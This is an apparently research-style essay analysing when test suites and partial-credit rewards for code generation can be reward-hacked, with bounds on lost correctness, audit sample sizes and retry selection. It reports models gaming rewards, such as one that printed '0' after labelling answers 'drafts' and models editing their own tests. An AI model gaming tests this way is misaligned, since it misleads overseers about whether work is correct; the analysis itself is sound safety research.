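The original theorem required only that at least two policies in the set behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this isn't enough, and adds the condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a single programming task, we can take them to be the probabilities of writing each program. If they all lie on one line, expected reward can only rise, fall or stay flat along it. Given one non-trivial reward, any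 other reward must then rank the policies in the same order, rank them in the reverse order, or be trivial, meaning it ranks them all equally.

Two policies always lie on a line. If the only choices are always writing A and always writing B, the proxy is trivial, because both programs pass. If the choices are A and C, the two rewards are equivalent. With all three programs, the policies sit at the corners of a triangle, so the theorem applies. It guarantees that some suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular test suite is one, so we have to check the suite directly.

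### One task and one program

Consider a single task and policies that always write the same program. There are three kinds of change to examine.

| Change of program | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 1 |
| A to C | falls from 1 to 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| B to C | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |

The rewards don't move in opposite directions in any row, and reversing the changes doesn't alter that, so the pair is unhackable. The case is interesting because neither reward is trivial and the two aren't equivalent.

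The true reward and the proxy are both simplifications of a finer reward that gives 2 to a correct program, 1 to a false accept and 0 to a rejected program. Skalse and colleagues note that two simplifications of the same reward are always unhackable with respect to each other. The proxy is not a simplification of the true reward, even though a test suite checks only part of what the specification requires. A simplification has to keep ties, and the proxy separates B and C, which the true reward treats alike. The true reward doesn't simplify the proxy either, because it separates A and B, which the proxy treats alike.

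A strict reversal on one task requires some wrong program to score higher than some correct one. When the proxy is all-or-nothing, this requires both a false accept and a false reject. The invalid empty-list test produces both, since A fails it and B passes. With that test in the suite, replacing A with B raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, so this one invalid test makes the pair hackable.

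A one-sided suite rules out this kind of reversal. Many of the audited suites for larger software tasks don't.

The protection also depends on giving false accepts exactly the same reward as correct programs. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for short code. A false accept that skips an awkward case may be shorter than any correct program, and would then get a higher reward. That would make the pair hackable, however small the bonus.

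A proxy that never understates the true reward can still be hackable. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy overly optimistic and argue that over-optimism covers most cases in a well-known collection of reward-hacking examples. Suppose the true reward can range from 0 to 1, and one behaviour has true and proxy rewards of 0.5, while another has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The proxy never understates the true reward, but it ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order. A one-sided suite avoids this on a single task because every correct program receives the highest possible proxy reward.

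### Two weak tasks are enough

With several tasks, a deterministic policy writes one program for each, and its expected true and proxy rewards are averages over the tasks. Suppose two tasks count equally, and each has a one-sided suite that accepts some wrong program. One policy solves the first task and fails the second, so both of its rewards are 0.5. Another policy writes a wrong program that the suite accepts for each task, so its true reward is 0 and its proxy reward is 1. Moving from the first policy to the second is a strict reversal, although neither task is hackable on its own.

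These are the same values as for the mixture of A and C against always writing B. Averaging over tasks has the same effect here as tossing a coin.

With n equally weighted tasks and deterministic policies, hacking requires false accepts on at least two tasks. In the one-sided model, the proxy reward is c + w, so if c falls while the proxy rises, w must rise by more than c falls. Since c changes in steps of 1/n, it must fall by at least one step, and w must rise by at least two. That is impossible if the policy can write false accepts for only one task. If it can write them for two, and can also solve one of these and fail the other, the true and proxy rewards are a hackable pair. Likewise, in the cleaning robot example, a proxy can safely ignore one room but not two.

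If tasks have unequal weights, one weak task can be enough to make a test suite hackable. Suppose a weak task has weight 0.6 and a perfectly tested one has weight 0.4. Solving the weak task and failing the other gives a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.6. Passing the weak task with a wrong program and solving the other lowers the true reward to 0.4 but raises the proxy reward to 1.

Real collections easily meet these conditions. Two tasks that accept a wrong patch would be enough, and Rajan counts 11 among the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The count is 11 rather than 14 because a check against the reference patches showed that three tasks passed only with the reference fix. A language model that always picks its most likely next token is nearly deterministic, but the single-task result doesn't apply to it because it is used on many tasks.

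### Random policies on one task

For a randomized policy on a single task, the two expected rewards depend only on the shares of its programs that are correct, falsely accepted and rejected. If policies can mix the available programs in any proportions, the pair of rewards is hackable exactly when programs of all three kinds are available.

Two policies prove that three classes are enough:

| Policy | Correct | False accept | Rejected | True reward | Proxy reward |
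|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| π′ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Moving from π to π′ doubles the pass rate and makes the policy less often correct.

The other direction holds because a strict reversal needs all three classes of program. Without false accepts, the proxy equals the true reward. Without correct programs, the true reward is always 0 and can't fall. Without rejected programs, the proxy is always 1 and can't rise.

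If all three classes are available, a harmful change is possible from any policy that writes some correct and some rejected programs. Moving one percentage point from the correct programs and one from the rejected programs to the false accepts raises the pass rate by one point and lowers the correct rate by one. For example, suppose a model writes correct programs 50 per cent of the time, false accepts 30 per cent and rejected programs 20 per cent. Shifting to 40, 50 and 10 per cent would raise its pass rate from 80 to 90 per cent.

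*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same three classes and also assumes no false rejects. It applies the definition to the successive policies that training produces. For these policies, whether the suite is unhackable depends on the model as well as the suite.

Models can produce false accepts without searching for them. Rajan examined 873 recorded attempts from a collection that developers had used to fine-tune a coding model. In 19.4 per cent of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the issue.

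### Policies that almost always pass

A test suite that accepts some wrong programs can be hackable even if we consider only policies with a pass rate of at least 1 − ε, the kind training aims for. Suppose one policy writes a correct program with probability 1 − ε and a rejected one otherwise, so its proxy and true rewards are both 1 − ε. A second policy that always writes a wrong program the suite accepts has a higher proxy reward, 1, but a true reward of 0.

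Moving from the first to the second raises proxy reward by ε and lowers true reward by 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, the pass rate rises from 99 to 100 per cent while the correct rate falls from 99 per cent to zero. Considering only high pass rates therefore still allows almost the largest possible loss of true reward.

The same two policies illustrate the part of Corollary 2 about nearly deterministic policies. One writes A 99 per cent of the time and C the rest, and the other always writes B. If the first never wrote C, the two would tie on the proxy and there would be no reversal. So the result for a single program no longer holds with even a small amount of randomness.

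Considering only policies with a correct rate of at least 1 − ε would limit the loss to ε, but choosing those policies would require knowing the true reward. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* notes that Theorem 1 also covers the set of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Keeping a trained model close to its base model may therefore make a harmful change smaller, but it doesn't make the reward unhackable.

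### Partial credit

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model learns nothing from a group of programs that all fail. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) gives this as the reason several recent projects reward the fraction of tests passed. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from, but the paper finds that when no program in the group passes every test, the resulting updates tend to cancel out and bring little progress towards full correctness.

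Partial credit also makes the reward hackable in cases where the all-or-nothing reward would be perfect. Suppose we add the test [−4, −2], with expected output −2, to the three original tests for the largest number in a list, and a policy can write only programs A, B and C. A passes all four tests, B passes three and C passes two. No wrong program passes every test, so the all-or-nothing reward equals the true reward. Partial credit gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

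A policy that writes A 40 per cent of the time and C otherwise has a true reward of 0.4 and earns partial credit of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A policy that always writes B never solves the task, so its true reward is 0, but it earns partial credit of 0.75. The proxy therefore ranks it above the first policy.

More generally, suppose that no wrong program passes every test and that a random policy can write correct programs. The pair is hackable exactly when the policy can also write two wrong programs with different scores. If all wrong programs score the same value s, a policy that writes a correct program with probability c has expected proxy reward s + (1 − s)c. This increases with c, so the two rewards are equivalent. If one wrong program scores s and another scores a larger value t, a policy that always writes the second earns t. A policy that writes a correct program with probability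 c and the first wrong program otherwise earns s + (1 − s)c, which is less than t for small enough positive c, even though this policy is correct more often.

With one task and deterministic policies, partial credit is still unhackable as long as correct programs score 1, because no wrong program can score more. Extra tests can remove false accepts, but even perfect tests don't prevent reversals between random policies if the reward for failing programs varies.

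Some designs reward programs for much less than passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) first defines the functional reward as the fraction of tests passed, then replaces it with a staged reward, partly because a program that passes no tests earns nothing under the first formula. Under the staged reward, a program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, with the remaining 0.4 divided among the tests. Ignoring the paper's separate reward for security, a policy that always prints a wrong answer earns at least 0.6, while one that solves the task half the time and otherwise writes invalid code earns 0.5 on average.

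*Agnostics* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems in Lua. A program that passed every test received a reward of 1, and one that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer received a smaller reward of 0.2. The model's total reward from wrong answers rose faster than its total reward from programs that passed every test. It often introduced its answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0".

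When only full passes count, models trained this way scored below another trained model from the same project. This doesn't show that training reduced correctness, because the comparison isn't with the model before training. But the reward does allow correctness to fall. A policy that always prints "0" and is always wrong earns 0.2, more than a policy that solves a tenth of the problems and crashes on the rest.

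### Ties can cost everything

The true reward can fall to zero even when a test suite is unhackable. Replacing A with B eliminates the true reward but leaves the proxy at 1, so the change doesn't count as hacking under the definition. Moya and colleagues make the same point about probabilities, showing that shifting them between correct responses and accepted errors leaves the reward unchanged. A policy's precision can therefore fall from 100 per cent to zero while its pass rate stays the same.

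*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explicitly allows such ties and defends its definition on the grounds that an unhackable proxy never gives a system an incentive to reduce the true reward. That is correct and useful, but the proxy gives no incentive to preserve the true reward either. If a wrong program is easier for a model to find than a correct one, equal rewards won't stop the model from settling on the wrong one.

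Other uses of the word do catch this change.

| Source | What "hack" or "hackable" refers to | Replacing A with B |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | rewards that rank two policies in strictly opposite orders | not a case of hacking |
| Moya and colleagues | a "hack" is an accepted wrong response; "reward hacking" follows Skalse and colleagues | more hacks, but no reward hacking |
| Rajan | a task whose tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference | possible only if the task is hackable |

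*Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies models that can edit their own tests, defines reward hacking as any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Under this definition, a policy hacks at rate w, so a policy that always writes B always hacks.

Counting individual outputs has the opposite weakness, because it can show more hacking when a policy has improved. Suppose a model moves from 40 per cent correct, 10 per cent falsely accepted and 50 per cent rejected to 50, 40 and 10 per cent. False accepts have quadrupled and precision has fallen from 80 to about 56 per cent, but the model solves the task more often. Moya and colleagues also note that the share of accepted errors can grow while correctness rises. If wrong answers do serious damage, the drop in precision may matter more than the extra correct programs, but it isn't a reversal between these two rewards.

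Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition of Skalse and colleagues too restrictive to identify reasonable proxies. They instead require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

A one-sided suite meets the first requirement whenever the base policy writes some correct and some rejected programs. The covariance of the two rewards is

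c − c(c + w) = c(1 − c − w),

which is the correct share multiplied by the rejected share. For the model with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it is 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.5 and 0.4, gives a correlation of 0.5.

Whether hacking then occurs depends on which policy the optimiser reaches. A policy with 60 per cent correct programs and 40 per cent false accepts is better than the base model, and one with these shares swapped is worse than the base model, but both get the highest possible proxy reward. This definition captures the loss of true reward, but we can't use it to classify a suite without knowing which of the equally rewarded policies the optimiser reaches. It also doesn't apply if the base policy always passes, because a constant reward has no correlation with anything.

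### How much the verdict "hackable" tells us

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training method would ever move between them. They stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a proxy is hackable.

They think the main difficulty is that the definition is symmetric, so swapping the true reward and the proxy never changes whether the pair counts as hackable. This matters for a proof checker such as Verus, which errs only by rejecting correct programs but is also hackable when policies can be random. A policy that always writes correct programs the checker can't verify has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Switching to a policy that writes a verifiable program 10 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise raises the proxy reward to 0.1 but lowers the true reward to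 0.1.

The proof checker and the test suite get the same verdict, but they are very different optimisation targets. If 99 per cent of a policy's programs pass the proof checker, at least 99 per cent are correct, whereas a policy with the same pass rate on the test suite might produce no correct programs.

Skalse and colleagues worry less about complex behaviour that has a high true reward and a low proxy reward, because an optimiser is unlikely to find it. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change. They worry more about simple behaviour of this kind, which could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward. The examples above start from simple behaviour, since a model that solves half its tasks and fails the rest is ordinary.

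They also suggest two ways to relax the definition. An approximate version would ignore misranked policies unless their true rewards differ by more than some ε. This doesn't help a one-sided suite when policies are random, because the loss in true reward can come arbitrarily close to 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a more lenient rule for its simulations, under which the gain in pass rate and the loss in true reward must both exceed ε. Under that rule, the gain can't exceed the share of programs the suite initially rejected, and the loss can't exceed the share that was initially correct. These shares add up to at most 1, so the gain and the loss can't both exceed 0.5. The suite is therefore unhackable at ε = 0.5 and hackable at any smaller value.

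A probabilistic version would measure the fraction of policy pairs that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. For one task, suppose we draw two policies uniformly from all possible mixtures of the three classes. If we subtract one policy's share of each class from the other's, the three differences add up to zero, so one has the opposite sign to the other two. By symmetry, it is equally likely to belong to each class. The rewards disagree exactly when it belongs to the false-accept class, because the correct and rejected shares then rise or fall together, so they disagree on one third of pairs.

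Uniform draws are only a convenient assumption. Skalse and colleagues note that any such count requires assumptions about which policies an optimiser is likely to encounter. Training starts from a particular base policy and moves away from it in small steps.

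## What can be guaranteed when every correct program passes?

A one-sided suite is usually hackable, but we can't tell from that alone how much correctness a policy can lose. The identity pass rate = c + w puts several limits on the loss. Most of them require an audit, in which someone judges whether a policy's programs are correct.

### Perfect policies stay in the running

Suppose some available policy solves every task. It has c = 1 and w = 0, so its pass rate is 100 per cent. No policy can pass more often, so maximising the pass rate never excludes the perfect policy. The search may still return a policy that ties with it, such as one that always writes wrong programs that pass.

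If no policy solves every task, the most correct one can score lower than a less correct one. For instance, a policy that solves 70 per cent of the tasks and fails the rest scores lower than one that solves 50 per cent and gets wrong programs past the tests on another 40 per cent.

This can't happen if a policy can choose its program for each task independently. The most correct policy then solves every solvable task. On the remaining tasks, we can swap in a false accept wherever one exists, which maximizes the pass rate without changing c. So some policy with the highest possible correct rate also has the highest possible pass rate. A trained model can't choose each program independently, because it uses the same weights to write all of them.

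If the tests reject some correct programs, the guarantee fails even for a perfect policy. If they reject its programs on a tenth of the tasks, it passes only 90 per cent of the time, and any policy that passes 95 per cent of the time replaces it, no matter how few of that other policy's programs are correct.

### How much the top scorer can lose

Let c_best and w_best be the rates of the most correct available policy, and c_top and w_top those of the policy with the highest pass rate. Then

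c_best ≤ c_best + w_best ≤ c_top + w_top.

The first step holds because w_best can't be negative, and the second because no policy passes more often than the top scorer. Subtracting c_top from both ends gives

c_best − c_top ≤ w_top.

The best policy therefore beats the top scorer by at most the top scorer's own false-accept rate. Suppose ten models attempt the same tasks, the top scorer passes 80 per cent of the time, and an audit finds that 5 per cent of its outputs are false accepts. It is correct 75 per cent of the time, and none of the other nine can be correct more than 80 per cent. Switching models could gain at most five points, and establishing this requires auditing only the top scorer.

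If optimisation stops at a policy whose pass rate is ε below the highest available, the same steps show that the loss is at most w + ε, where w is that policy's false-accept rate. When choosing among ten measured models, ε is zero on the tasks they attempted. In training, nobody knows the highest pass rate a reachable policy could have, so the only safe assumption is 100 per cent. Then ε = 1 − c − w, and the bound becomes c_best − c ≤ 1 − c, which is true of every policy because c_best is at most 1.

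The bound means only that no policy's correct rate can exceed the highest pass rate, so it is just as uninformative when the top scorer passes every time.

A result by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, illustrates this. They analyse a method that samples programs from a base model until one passes, and compare it with the best policy that stays within a set distance of the base model. If that distance is large enough to allow a fully correct policy, their formula for the loss is

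(1 − c) × (1 − J × c / (c + w)),

where c and w are the base model's rates on the task. J is the share of correct programs the tests accept minus the share of wrong programs they accept. For a one-sided suite, J = 1 − w / (1 − c), and the formula reduces to w / (c + w). That is the false-accept rate of the new policy, since all its outputs pass. With c = 0.5 and w = 0.3 it is 0.375, which we could have found by subtracting the precision, 0.625, from 1.

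The bound is somewhat loose when the comparison policy must stay closer to the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues measure distance by how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs. With a limit of 1.5 on this average, the best permitted policy in this example is correct about 85.4 per cent of the time. Sampling until a program passes has an average of 1.25 and loses about 0.229 relative to that policy, while the bound on the loss is 0.375.

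Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general bound for choosing the option with the highest value of any proxy. The loss is at most the sum of two terms:

- the smallest value, over all options, of the option's shortfall from the best one plus the amount by which the proxy underrates it
- the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any option.

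The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy doesn't badly underrate. The second is small only if the proxy doesn't badly overrate any option. A one-sided suite never underrates a policy, so the first term is at most zero. The second is the largest w of any available policy, which is 1 if some policy can write a wrong program that the suite accepts every time. Their theorem can't give a tighter bound, because it has to hold whichever option wins. Once we know the winner, we can replace the largest w with the winner's own.

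### What false rejects add to the loss

With a share f of false rejects, the pass rate is c − f + w, and the comparison of pass rates becomes

c_best − f_best + w_best ≤ c_top − f_top + w_top.

Dropping w_best and f_top, which can only reduce the loss, leaves

c_best − c_top ≤ w_top + f_best.

An audit of the top scorer can estimate w_top, but nobody can audit f_best without knowing which policy is best. Suppose the best policy is correct 90 per cent of the time, but the suite rejects a third of its correct programs, so the policy passes only 60 per cent of the time. Another policy passes 65 per cent of the time and has a w of 5 per cent. An audit of the second policy would find that its w is low, but choosing it over the best policy loses 30 percentage points of correctness.

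We can still put an upper limit on f_best by auditing the tasks, because no policy's false-reject rate can exceed the share of tasks whose tests reject some correct program. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as over-strict. If they had found every such task, the bound for that benchmark would be w_top plus 23 points. For the unrepaired SWE-Gym tasks, 55 per cent of which have over-strict tests, the bound would be at least 55 points and of little use.

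### Ruling out rivals without auditing them

Suppose an audit shows that policy A is correct on 70 per cent of a set of tasks, and policy B passes the tests on only 65 per cent of them. B's correct rate can't exceed its pass rate, so we know B is worse than A without reading any of B's programs. If B had passed 75 per cent, we couldn't tell which policy was better. We also couldn't tell without the audit of A, even if A passed 95 per cent.

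Branch and bound, a standard method for optimisation problems with whole-number variables, discards candidates in the same way. Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, traces it to three independent sources from 1957 to 1960. The method splits the possible solutions into groups and calculates an upper bound on the solution values in each group, usually by solving an easier "relaxed" problem that drops the whole-number requirement. If a group's upper bound is below the value of a solution already found, the method discards the whole group.

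*Branch-and-Bound Methods for Integer Programming* (1998) gives the example of maximising 13x + 8y for non-negative whole numbers with x + 2y ≤ 10 and 5x + 2y ≤ 20. The search finds x = 2, y = 4, which gives 58. For the group of solutions with x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 2, the relaxed problem has a maximum of 57.6. No solution in that group can reach 58, so the search discards the group. The 58 corresponds to A's audited correct rate and the 57.6 to B's pass rate.

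Branch and bound algorithms often examine the group with the highest upper bound next. Auditing policies in this order is efficient. Suppose five models pass 90, 82, 74, 65 and 60 per cent of the same tasks.

1. The audit of the first finds that it is correct on 55 per cent, so any of the other four might be better.
2. The second turns out to be correct on 70 per cent, which rules out the last two.
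3. The third could still be better, because it passes 74 per cent. Its audit finds 68 per cent.

The second model is therefore the most correct of the five, and three audits were enough to show it.

Cook also quotes the mathematician Harold Kuhn on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Kuhn observed that if the best solution to a relaxed version is a tour, it also solves the original problem. Similarly, if an audit of the top scorer finds no false accepts, then w_top = 0 in the loss bound, so no available policy is more correct.

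The comparison of A and B depends on three conditions, one of which is that the suite rarely rejects correct programs. If it rejects correct programs from B, B's correct rate can be as high as B's pass rate plus B's f. The median leading submission to SWE-bench Verified may have an f of up to about 0.09, so a five-point lead isn't enough to settle the comparison on that benchmark.

The audit must also be large enough. If it covers every task, the comparison is exact for those tasks. If 140 of 200 randomly chosen outputs are correct, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for A's correct rate runs from about 63 to 76 per cent, so B might still be better. With 350 correct out of 500, the lower end is about 65.8 per cent, which is barely enough even if we know B's pass rate exactly.

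Finally, B's pass rate has to be measured under the conditions in which people will use B. If B may retry until a program passes, its pass rate can climb towards 100 per cent. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give a different criterion for this case, which does require an audit of B. If A's correct rate on a single attempt is higher than the share of B's passing programs that are correct, no number of retries lets B catch up. They found that some weaker models could never match one attempt by GPT-4o when HumanEval's original tests filtered the programs and a much larger set of tests determined which were correct.

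### How many programs to audit

If an audit finds no false accepts, the usual error bar has zero width, because it is a multiple of √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where θ is the share of false accepts found in a sample of n. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for small benchmarks, partly because it implies certainty whenever a model gets everything right or everything wrong.

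The exact calculation is short. If the true false-accept rate is w, the chance of seeing none among n independent outputs is (1 − w)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of w at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

w = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 the limit is 0.99 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes almost 3,000 outputs. One false accept among 300 outputs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

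This limit is one-sided. For the same data, the two-sided 95 per cent intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend have upper ends of about 1.3 per cent (Wilson's interval) and 1.2 per cent (a Bayesian interval).

A one-sided suite reduces the auditor's reading, because every program that fails is wrong and need not be read. If 240 of the 300 outputs pass, the auditor reads only those 240. If the auditor instead reads 300 passing programs and finds no errors, the 1 per cent limit applies to the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Multiplying that limit by a pass rate of 80 per cent gives a limit of 0.8 per cent on w.

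Suppose the top scorer among ten measured models passes 80 per cent of the time, and an audit of 300 of its outputs finds no false accepts. With 95 per cent confidence, w is below 1 per cent. If we ignore sampling error in the pass rates, the model is correct at least 79 per cent of the time, and none of the other nine is more than one percentage point better. A low w doesn't by itself indicate a good model, since a model that fails every test has a w of zero.

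The calculation assumes that the outputs are a random sample from the policy and tasks of interest. The limit no longer applies after further training, which can change w. The calculation also assumes that the audit didn't influence the choice of policy. If someone audits ten policies and picks one because its sample was clean, a simple correction divides the 5 per cent by ten, which raises the limit from 1 to about 1.75 per cent.

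The outputs must be independent too. Suppose the 300 programs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and attempts at the same task always have the same result. The sample then has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues tested error bars on simulated benchmarks with related questions, and found that even the standard correction for clustering was unreliable with little data.

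### When the judge misses errors

The most important assumption is that the auditor recognises a wrong program. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects when a trial records none.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a conversational agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, so the formula above would give a defect rate below 3 per cent. But human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

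An AI judge had been scoring the conversations, but the gate didn't use its scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125 and the gate still flagged none, so its count of zero failures gave almost no information about quality.

If a judge catches a known share s of false accepts, a clean sample limits only s × w, and dividing that limit by s gives the limit on w. In an earlier batch, the ordering agent's gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers found, or 22 per cent. At that rate, a clean audit of 300 outputs would limit w to about 4.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. But s = 2/9 is a rough estimate, and as s approaches zero, a clean sample no longer limits w.

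*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction for an imperfect judge, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real errors the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases it does not flag. A judge that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the correction formula becomes 0/0. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from such a judge.

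### A checker that never accepts a wrong program

For a proof checker such as Verus, which errs only by rejecting correct programs, the pass rate is c − f.

| | One-sided test suite | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | c + w | c − f |
| If a program passes | it may be wrong | it is correct |
| If a program fails | it is wrong | it may be correct |
| A policy that solves every task | always has the top pass rate | may have a low pass rate |
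| Most that the top scorer can lose | its own w | the best policy's f |

The last row follows from the general bound, because w_top is zero for a proof checker. We can't audit the remaining term, f_best, so we may never learn whether a much better policy exists. With the test suite, auditing the top scorer is enough to bound how far it falls short of the best policy.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that the two errors also differ when a model can try again. If a proof checker rejects a correct program, the model can keep writing programs until one passes, which only takes more computing. This fails only if the checker rejects every correct program the model can write. If a test suite accepts a wrong program, the search stops there, and more computing doesn't help distinguish that program from a correct one.

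The two kinds of checker can also be combined. If a proof checker accepts 70 per cent of A's programs and a one-sided suite accepts 65 per cent of B's on the same tasks, A is better than B, and nobody has to audit either of them. This comparison requires both checkers to use the same specification and A to write programs that the proof checker can verify.

### Optimism without feedback

The loss bound is closely related to the theory of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. One successful strategy is "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes as considering every environment that fits the data so far, picking the most favourable, and doing what would be best there. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm applies this by calculating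 a range of plausible averages for each option and choosing the option whose range has the highest upper end.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that each choice loses at most the width of the chosen option's range, as long as the ranges contain the true averages. The best option's true average is at most its upper end, which is at most the chosen option's upper end. The same argument gives the loss bound when pass rates replace the upper ends and correct rates replace the true averages.

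Each time UCB chooses an option, it observes a reward from that option, and the width of that option's range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n choices. An overrated option therefore can't stay ranked first for long, and the total loss over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T. A fixed test suite gives no such feedback. It accepts the same wrong programs however many times it is run, so w stays the same and the total loss over T tasks can grow in proportion to T.

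When no new data will arrive, Buckman and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Choosing the option with the highest proof-checker pass rate is pessimistic in this sense, because the pass rate is a lower bound on correctness. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) relates the loss from a pessimistic choice to how hard it is to predict the value of the best option. For a proof checker, this difficulty corresponds to f_best.

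With only a one-sided suite, the nearest substitute is to subtract an audited upper limit on w from each policy's pass rate and choose the policy with the highest result. This requires auditing every policy still in contention. A policy that passes 90 per cent of the time, with w at most 30 per cent, scores 60 and ranks below one that passes 75 per cent of the time, with w at most 1 per cent, which scores 74.

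## How does correctness change as selection on the tests gets stronger?

When a one-sided suite is used to select among a fixed model's outputs, stronger selection makes the selected program correct more often, up to a ceiling equal to the model's precision, which is the share of its passing programs that are correct. This holds on any single task, even though such suites are usually hackable. Selection treats all passing programs alike, so the ratio of correct programs to false accepts stays the same. The claim fails if the tests reject too many correct programs. Over many tasks, precision can fall while correctness rises.

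### Trying until a program passes

Suppose a model makes up to N independent attempts at one task and returns the first program that passes. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct. Let f be the probability that a *wrong* program passes (and not, as in earlier formulas, the share of false rejects, which is zero here). An attempt passes if it is correct, or if it is wrong and the tests miss the fault, so the pass rate is

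a = p + f(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, 80 per cent of the programs are wrong and a tenth of those pass, so a = 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. The precision is p / a, or about 0.71.

The chance of returning a correct program follows in three steps.

1. The first k − 1 attempts all fail with probability (1 − a)^(k−1).
2. Attempt k is then correct, and therefore passes, with probability p. So the model returns a correct program at attempt k with probability (1 − a)^(k−1) × p.
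3. Adding these terms for k = 1 to N, which form a geometric series, gives

(p / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. The first is the precision, which doesn't depend on N.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct program | Returns a false accept | Nothing passes | Correct if the tests were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 20% |
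| 3 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 49% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 4% | 89% |
| no limit | 71% | 29% | 0% | 100% |

Retrying helps only by raising the chance that the model produces a program that passes the tests. A program that passes on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a more general formula that allows for false rejects and for several models sharing the attempts. The proof also covers a system that makes all N attempts and returns a random passing program. Iyengar shows that the loss compared with perfect tests is at most N × f(1 − p), the expected number of false accepts among the N attempts. A weak suite can therefore look almost perfect when a model makes only a few attempts. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover a model that reads the error messages from one attempt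 before making the next.

Early work on repeated sampling often counted a problem as solved if a program passed its tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that 250 attempts per issue raised a model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, from 15.9 to 56 per cent. The 56 per cent is the share of issues for which at least one patch passed the tests. In the example above, the same measure at ten attempts would be 96 per cent, although the model returns a correct program only 69 per cent of the time.

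### Reweighting the base model

Retrying is a crude form of selection, because a program either passes or gets thrown away. A smoother form makes high-reward programs more likely by a chosen amount. It is also the ideal solution to a common training problem, in which a policy q should earn a high reward without moving far from the base model:

maximise (expected proxy reward of q) − β × KL(q, base).

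The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from the base model. It is the average, over q's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each program is under q than under the base model, and it is zero if the two policies are the same. The objective penalises this divergence with weight β, an approach called KL regularisation.

The best policy multiplies each program's base probability by exp(t × proxy reward), where t = 1/β, and divides by a constant Z(t) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* by showing that the objective for any policy q equals β log Z(t) minus β times the divergence between q and this reweighted policy. The objective is therefore highest when the two policies are identical.

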